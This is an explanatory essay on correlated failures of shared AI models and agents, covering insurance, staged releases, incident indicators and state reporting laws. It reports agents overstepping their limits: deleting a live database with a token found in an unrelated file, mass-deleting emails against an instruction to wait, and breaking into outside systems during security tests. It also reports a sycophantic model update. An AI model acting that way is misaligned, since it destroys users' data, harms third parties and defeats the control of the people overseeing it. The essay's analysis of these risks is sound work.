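On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had around 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

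ChatGPT's users could hardly have prevented this by checking more carefully, since none of them chose the update. People also struggle to recognise flattery as a fault when it is directed at them. OpenAI's trial had the same weakness, because asking users what they like is a poor way to find out whether a model flatters them too much. There is no good count of the harm. GPT-4o was mostly answering questions at the time, but an agent with the same fault might have agreed to a user's bad plan and carried it out.

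The closest comparison from ordinary software, and a much better documented one, is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. The security company sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its software, and Windows machines that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already hit 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Staff had to repair many of the affected machines by hand. The analytics firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

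CrowdStrike had checked the file with an automated tool, but a bug in the tool let it through. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the software as a precaution, but this didn't protect them because their choice didn't apply to this kind of file. A firm that postpones updates to its AI model could have the same problem if its provider can still change the instructions or tools around the model.

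### Why insurers are nervous

Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer that covers the 1,000 firms for $1,500 each and pays $100,000 per loss would collect $1.5 million a year and expect to pay out $1 million. With independent losses, its payouts would exceed $2 million in fewer than one year out of 500. With the correlation of 0.1 described earlier, it would pay out about $32 million in one year out of 100, which is more than twenty years of premiums.

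Some insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI from their policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

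These exclusions are weak evidence that a shared disaster is likely, because insurers also avoid risks they can't yet price, and AI has little claims history. Some insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate cover for AI failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also notes that each provider maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, so a flaw in one family might not affect the others.

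With an exclusion, a firm that uses agents bears more of the loss itself. This gives the firm a stronger reason to check, but it also makes its customers less likely to be compensated if the firm goes bankrupt.

### What sharing is good for

Sharing a model can also make severe failures rarer, because one user's failure can lead to a fix for everyone. The 1,000 firms in the running example complete 2.5 million tasks a year. If they share a model with a fault that causes a severe failure once in 10,000 tasks, they will have about five severe failures a week. A provider that notices the pattern after ten failures could fix the fault for everyone in a little over two weeks. If each firm instead had its own model with its own fault, an average firm would wait four years for its first severe failure, and fixing that fault would not help the other firms. Together, the firms would have about 250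 severe failures in the first year, compared with ten if they shared a model and the provider fixed it.

This is a strong argument for sharing, and it fits many everyday faults. But it holds only if the failures occur one at a time and somebody notices and reports them. A silent defect in model-written code could spread through thousands of products before anyone connects the cases. If a trigger affects everyone on the same morning, there are no early cases to learn from.

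Ross and colleagues found that giving traders the same information can make prices in a simulated market more accurate or less. As they replaced random traders with language models, prices followed the asset's true value more closely, because the models all acted on the same good information. They then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the available estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors now grew as more models took part, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. The commentary told the models to trade on the lower figure, so they were partly following instructions. Using a mix of different models would probably not have helped much, because they would all have read the same commentary.

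### Releasing in stages

A provider can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. CrowdStrike adopted this practice for its configuration files after the outage. It would almost certainly have reduced the damage, since machines crashed as soon as they received the faulty file.

Releasing an update to a few firms first works less well for rare faults. Suppose a provider releases an update to 50 of the 1,000 firms for a week, during which they complete about 2,400 tasks. A fault that affects one task in 100 would cause about 24 failures, enough for the provider to notice, and the other 950 firms would avoid about 460 more. A fault that affects one task in 10,000 has only about a 21% chance of appearing during that week. An attacker who has found a weakness can also wait to exploit it until every firm has the update.

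The GPT-4o episode shows another limit, since OpenAI did run a small trial first. A trial helps only if the provider measures the right thing and is willing to stop when testers have doubts. Delay can also do harm, because when an update repairs a dangerous flaw, the firms that receive it last are exposed longest. A provider may therefore have good reason to send out urgent fixes faster than new features.

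### Using more than one model

Using different models limits how many firms a single fault can reach, but it means that some firms use a less reliable model. Suppose the best model gives all its users a loss in 1% of years, and the second-best does so in 1.2%. If all 1,000 firms use the best model, they will have an average of 10 losses a year in total, and they will all fail together about once a century. If half of them switch to the second-best, the average rises to 11 losses, and failures that hit at least 500 firms become more frequent. But if the two models fail independently, all 1,000 firms will have a loss in the same year only about once in 8,000 years.

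Models make similar errors, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' failures, all the firms would fail in the same year about once in 180 years. That is still better than once a century, but the benefit of accepting a worse model is much smaller than it would be if the failures were independent. Diversity is most valuable where a simultaneous failure would be far worse than scattered ones, as with hospitals or payment systems, and is hard to justify for drafting emails.

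Buyers also can't rely on brand names to judge whether two models are really different. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. A firm that wants a second model as a reviewer can test the pair with planted errors, as it would test two human reviewers.

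The most independent check on an agent may be a limit on its permissions rather than another model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues, using models with invented numbers, that redundancy, detection and the ability to reverse mistakes control only the risk that is separate for each agent, and that reducing the shared risk requires structural prevention. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an offline backup that each firm can restore for itself would still work when a thousand firms need one on the same day. But it is a good reason to limit permissions. If an agent can't delete the customer database, the data is protected from deletion by that agent even when its reviewer has the same blind spot.

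## Have severe agent failures already begun, and would typical use have warned of them?

AI agents have already deleted a company's live database and broken into strangers' computer systems. These failures did far more harm than an ordinary error, though they killed nobody and caused far less than the billion-dollar losses that new American state laws on AI target. In three well-documented cases from 2026, the people in charge had learned little about the danger from their own experience, and most of the warnings came from other sources.

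### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Crane, had a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, a key that lets software give commands to another company's service, and found one in an unrelated file. With one command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

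The deletion took nine seconds. According to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Crane was watching but had no chance to step in. The other safeguards were written instructions. One forbade destructive commands in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. The reply got a lot of attention, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

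Crane hasn't said how many tasks the agent had completed safely before. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," but there had been public warnings. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that an agent made by Replit had wiped a database in July 2025. Crane's post lists earlier trouble with Cursor, including a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files after the user had told it not to run anything.

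The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. The data loss was reversible, but the recovery came too late to prevent Saturday's disruption.

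Any other Railway customer whose agent could find a sufficiently powerful token was at the same risk. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the command the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that command for everyone.

### Weeks of success on a small inbox

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that manages inboxes and calendars. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When she tried it on her real one, the agent started deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

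Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, in which an agent running out of working memory compresses the earlier part of its session. She said the agent lost the instruction to wait during compaction. Yue had also removed the settings she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

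Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an attempt to delete them. It is unclear whether Yue got them back. This was probably not a severe failure in the running example's sense, but the same fault could be severe in an inbox that a law firm depends on.

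Yue's explanation for her mistake was "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks." Those weeks were even weaker evidence than a small sample normally is, because the rule of three, which turns a clean record into an upper bound on the failure rate, assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. If the toy inbox never filled the agent's memory, even ten years of success on it wouldn't have revealed the fault, though the failure may have been quite likely on the real inbox. Other users were exposed in the same way if their only safeguard was an instruction given early in a long session.

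### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The models were instructed to attack fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

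The record before these discoveries looked excellent. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them, about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. Four of the six break-ins were at the same organisation. Even Anthropic, which has far better records than any of its customers, acknowledged in September that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had seen milder forms in earlier models, which sometimes explained away inconvenient evidence or took reckless steps to finish a task.

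Oversight relied mostly on the test environment being sealed. Anthropic had turned off its products' safeguards, as companies normally do when measuring what a model can do, and nobody was monitoring the logs during the tests. The models obtained passwords and private data, and one deleted records. Even after changing its passwords, an organisation can't erase copies of its data that others hold. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

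One outside partner had built the environments where all four incidents occurred, so a single misunderstanding about internet access exposed several models. This kind of common-cause failure can affect many users of one supplier at once.

These incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent will fail. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, which seems reasonable. It found that the software that reviews risky actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. But Anthropic took time to understand even its own cases. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

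### Permissions, backups and undo

In all three cases, a fairly simple limit would have prevented or greatly reduced the harm, even if no one had predicted the failure.

At PocketOS, the obvious safeguard would have been a more limited token. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, whereas Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the sign-up process didn't make the choice clear. The disagreement matters less than it seems because the narrower tokens only limit which projects or environments a token can reach. A token limited to staging would have saved the database, but one limited to production, where PocketOS presumably managed its addresses, might not have. A token that could only change web addresses would have been safest.

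Yue's agent needed to read emails and make suggestions. If it had been unable to delete anything, losing her instruction would have done no harm. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents in the security tests would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Separate backups rescued PocketOS, but Crane didn't know about them. A copy that he controlled and had practised restoring could have ended the outage on Friday evening. The delay that Railway has since added would have worked too, because Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. Undo is much less useful for failures that nobody notices quickly. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents took place in January, and the company didn't find it until August, long after a 48-hour window would have closed.

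Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't give itself, such as a reply to a text message. This could help if such requests were rare. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission requests, and people would probably approve most text message requests too if they got one for every routine action.

Limits also have drawbacks. An agent that can't delete anything leaves its user some of the cleanup, and a company that has promised to erase a customer's data may not want to keep it for another two days. But unlike the failures, these drawbacks are usually small and easy to foresee.

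### When agents exceed their authority

In both the PocketOS and Yue deletions, the agent did something that nobody had asked it to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents do this. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Each task came with a list of actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but gave it no permission to post there.

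The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The best combination did so in 10.5% of runs and the worst in 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures in the task than under malicious instructions planted by an outsider (23.5% against 17.6% in matched tasks).

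It would be a mistake to conclude that one in five of an agent's everyday tasks goes beyond what the user authorised, although Zhang and colleagues come close to putting it that way. They built the tasks from known failures, and each task puts the agent under some pressure that might lead it to overstep. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, whereas a real company might have blocked them. The test measures how often agents overstep in situations chosen because agents have overstepped in them. To get a rate for ordinary use, one would have to multiply by how often such situations arise:

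$$\text{rate in use} = \text{share of tasks with such a situation} \times \text{rate in those situations}$$

Nobody has measured what share of real tasks resembles the test. If the share is one in 1,000, and agents behave as they did in the test, they would exceed their authority about once in 5,200 tasks. If it is one in ten, they would do so about once in 52 tasks.

The rate could also be too low for some kinds of work. The judges counted only the actions on each list, so they would have missed any other overstep. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so they couldn't show what happens when an agent loses an instruction hours into a job. The figure also isn't a rate of severe failure, because more than a third of the oversteps came in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, such as reacting to one's own code submission without permission.

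The comparisons within the test are more useful than the headline number. Agents that finished more tasks were neither better nor worse at staying within their authority. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also always replied and never got tired, unlike a person with dozens of requests to answer.

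### Three dates

People who argue about whether the risks of agents have "become real" often have different dates in mind. The capability date is when an agent could first cause a certain harm. The exposure date is when people give it the necessary access and stop checking closely. The event date is when the harm happens and somebody reports it.

The capability date for deleting databases was no later than July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted one. PocketOS's exposure began when its agent could read a file containing a token with unrestricted permissions. The event occurred on April 24, 2026, and Crane published his account the next day. In Anthropic's January incident, about seven months passed between the harm and its discovery, so even the event date can be ambiguous.

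The gap between exposure and the event can last for years. Suppose 10,000 users each give an agent 2,500 tasks a year, and each task has a 1-in-100-million chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 per task, the same as from severe failures in the running example. Together the users complete 25 million tasks a year, so if the failures are independent, the chance of a year without a disaster is

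$$(1-10^{-8})^{25{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.25} \approx 78\%$$

The chance of a quiet period depends heavily on how rare the failure is:

| Chance of disaster per task | Average wait for the first | Chance of one clean year | Chance of five clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 5 months | 8% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 4 years | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 40 years | 98% | 88% |

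With odds of 1 in 100 million, these users would face an expected loss of $250 million a year, yet would most likely see no failure in the first two years. A single user would wait 40,000 years on average to see one, so personal experience gives no useful warning.

Years without a severe failure are weak evidence of safety. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent has this fault should lower that to 44% after one year without a failure, and to 32% after three.

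The example assumes only 10,000 users, but many more could be using the same agent. Ten million users, each doing the same number of tasks, would have about 250 such disasters a year, which would be widely known. A long period without any is therefore strong evidence against a fault that could occur in any office on any day. It is much weaker evidence about agents that control something unusual, such as a payment network, because few agents have that access. It is also weak evidence if the fault could affect everyone but needs a trigger that hasn't occurred yet.

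### Signs of exposure

A severe failure may happen long after a society becomes exposed to it. To know how exposed it is in the meantime, the society needs something else to measure, and there are several candidates.

| Indicator | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directive share | How often people hand over whole tasks | Leaves out what the agent can access and whether anyone checks later |
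| Average success | How often agents finish the job | Dominated by ordinary errors |
| Unreviewed irreversible actions | How often an agent could do lasting damage with nobody looking | Somebody has to judge what is truly irreversible |
| Near misses | Dangerous actions that someone stopped or that happened to do no harm | Depends on how hard people look |
| Incident reports | Harm that has happened and come to light | Late, and skewed towards cases that people publicise |

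The directive share on Claude.ai has gone both up and down since early 2025, and it would look the same whether the tasks were translations or changes to a live database. The average success rate is also a poor warning of severe failures. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how often an agent completed its tasks and how often it exceeded its authority, so success rates could easily rise while exposure to severe failures grows.

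The most informative measure would be the number of irreversible actions that agents take without review, weighted by how much damage the worst of them could do. Anthropic has estimated that 0.8% of its agents' actions are irreversible, and it could make this estimate much more useful by publishing how many of those actions nobody reviewed. Classifying actions would still be hard, because a company can find out which ones it can undo only by trying to undo them. Crane, for example, thought he had backups, then thought his data was gone, and was wrong both times.

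Near misses are useful to track because they are more common than disasters. If the 10,000 users in the example have 100 near misses for every disaster, they will have about 25 a year, enough to notice if the number doubles. Looking for near misses can be a large task. In its wider search for security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about. That is good news, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. A near-miss count can also rise because a company has started looking harder, so it means little without a description of the search.

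Incident reports are the most concrete evidence and usually the latest. The public knows about the PocketOS and Yue incidents because both posted about them. Yue's post had close to 10 million views (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Many companies would rather keep such failures quiet, and the organisations that Claude broke into couldn't have reported something they hadn't noticed. First reports also go out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, but the AI Incident Database adds that Railway helped recover the data. Someone who adds up losses from such entries could overestimate the total for known cases and miss the unreported ones.

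### What California and New York will learn

Two American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers, companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power, to report some incidents. California's law requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

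New York's rules, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027. They give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. The 24-hour rule is the same.

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it leads to death or injury
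- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's list is very similar, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specific things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A faulty update that led thousands of agents to delete their users' data might do $5 billion of damage and still not clearly qualify, unless the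 deletions counted as evading control.

On a plain reading of these definitions, developers wouldn't have had to report any of the three cases from 2026. None involved injuries or anything near $1 billion in damage. The security tests did involve break-ins, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done, and it published its findings even though the definitions didn't appear to require a report.

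Most near misses will also stay out of the reports. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Developers must still report deception by a model even if it hurts nobody. This exception is worthwhile because a model that evades its monitoring could make every other indicator unreliable.

Officials will learn more than the public. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records laws. Large developers must also regularly send the states confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public gets a yearly report with anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. An incident in February 2027 might not appear in California's report until January 2028,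 and the report would not name the developer.

Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could help an attacker or discourage a company from being frank. The narrow definitions also spare officials from having to handle large numbers of reports about deleted emails. But a yearly report could contain no incidents even when exposure is high, and in the example above this would be expected 78% of the time.

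### Do small failures give warning in time?

An optimist can reply that big disasters rarely come without smaller ones first, and that people learn from those. The PocketOS incident supports this view quite well. It badly disrupted Crane's business for a weekend, the news reached millions of people, and within days Railway had made deletions reversible for all its customers. When a customer, sungkhum, asked on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the reply was that a two-day grace period was already in place. PocketOS largely recovered, and its failure may have prevented many others.

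Typical use can sometimes warn of a disaster. Suppose the fault that causes the 1-in-100-million disaster also causes a minor failure 100 times as often. The 10,000 users would then have about 25 minor failures a year, and there is a 99% chance that one would come before the first disaster. But somebody has to recognise the minor failure and report it. If users report only one in 25, the first report takes a year to arrive on average, and there is a 20% chance that the disaster comes first. Time spent finding and fixing the cause adds to the risk.

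All this assumes that the minor and severe failures have the same cause. A user could see an agent make many mistakes with date formats and still not learn that it can find a powerful token in an unrelated file. Yue had no minor failure to learn from, because her small inbox lacked the condition that caused the severe one. She might have had a warning if she had tested the agent on the full inbox without permission to delete anything.

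In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) describes how a run of successes could lead to a worse failure. Suppose a company lets agents respond first when its computer systems break down. They fix many routine problems, which requires permission to act without waiting for a person. Then they try to fix a problem that is too complex for them and make it worse. The people who step in have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did. This prediction has no data behind it, but the mechanism is plausible. The routine problems would give little warning, because the agents handled them well.

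Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. Replit's accident was in the news nine months before PocketOS lost its database, and the reports about Cursor were public. Anthropic had described milder versions of what its models did in the security tests, but its audits still missed how bad the behaviour could get. Small failures seem to work best as warnings when they are visible, have an obvious fix, and happen to a company that can apply the fix for everybody. Railway's case met all three conditions, but a silent defect would not be visible.

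### Exposure is not a countdown

Treating exposure as proof that a disaster is close would be just as wrong. In the example, the chance of a disaster in the next year is 22%, and it is still 22% after five quiet years. The risk doesn't build up over those years, so the disaster isn't "overdue". If anything, the quiet years suggest that the failure is rarer than feared.

Exposure alone also doesn't reveal the failure rate. If the true rate were 1 in 10 billion, the same 10,000 users would go 400 years on average before a failure. That difference should affect how much they spend on precautions. A precaution that costs $1 per task and halves the risk prevents $5 of expected loss per task if the rate is 1 in 100 million, but only five cents if it is 1 in 10 billion. It is worth buying only in the first case, although the users' access and habits are identical in both.

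The rate of severe failures can fall while exposure to them grows. When Anthropic recreated parts of the security incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one test, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, and 30% is still far too high, but it is an improvement. Exposure can also fall even as people use agents more. For example, since Railway's change, customers have had two days to recover a volume that an agent deletes.

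Dramatic cases make this mistake easier to make, because news reports rarely include the number of tasks that went well. Crane has more reason than most to be wary, but he told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day. An agent that saves a small company hours of work each day may be worth an occasional weekend of disruption, provided that its token can't delete the database and the company has tested a backup stored elsewhere.
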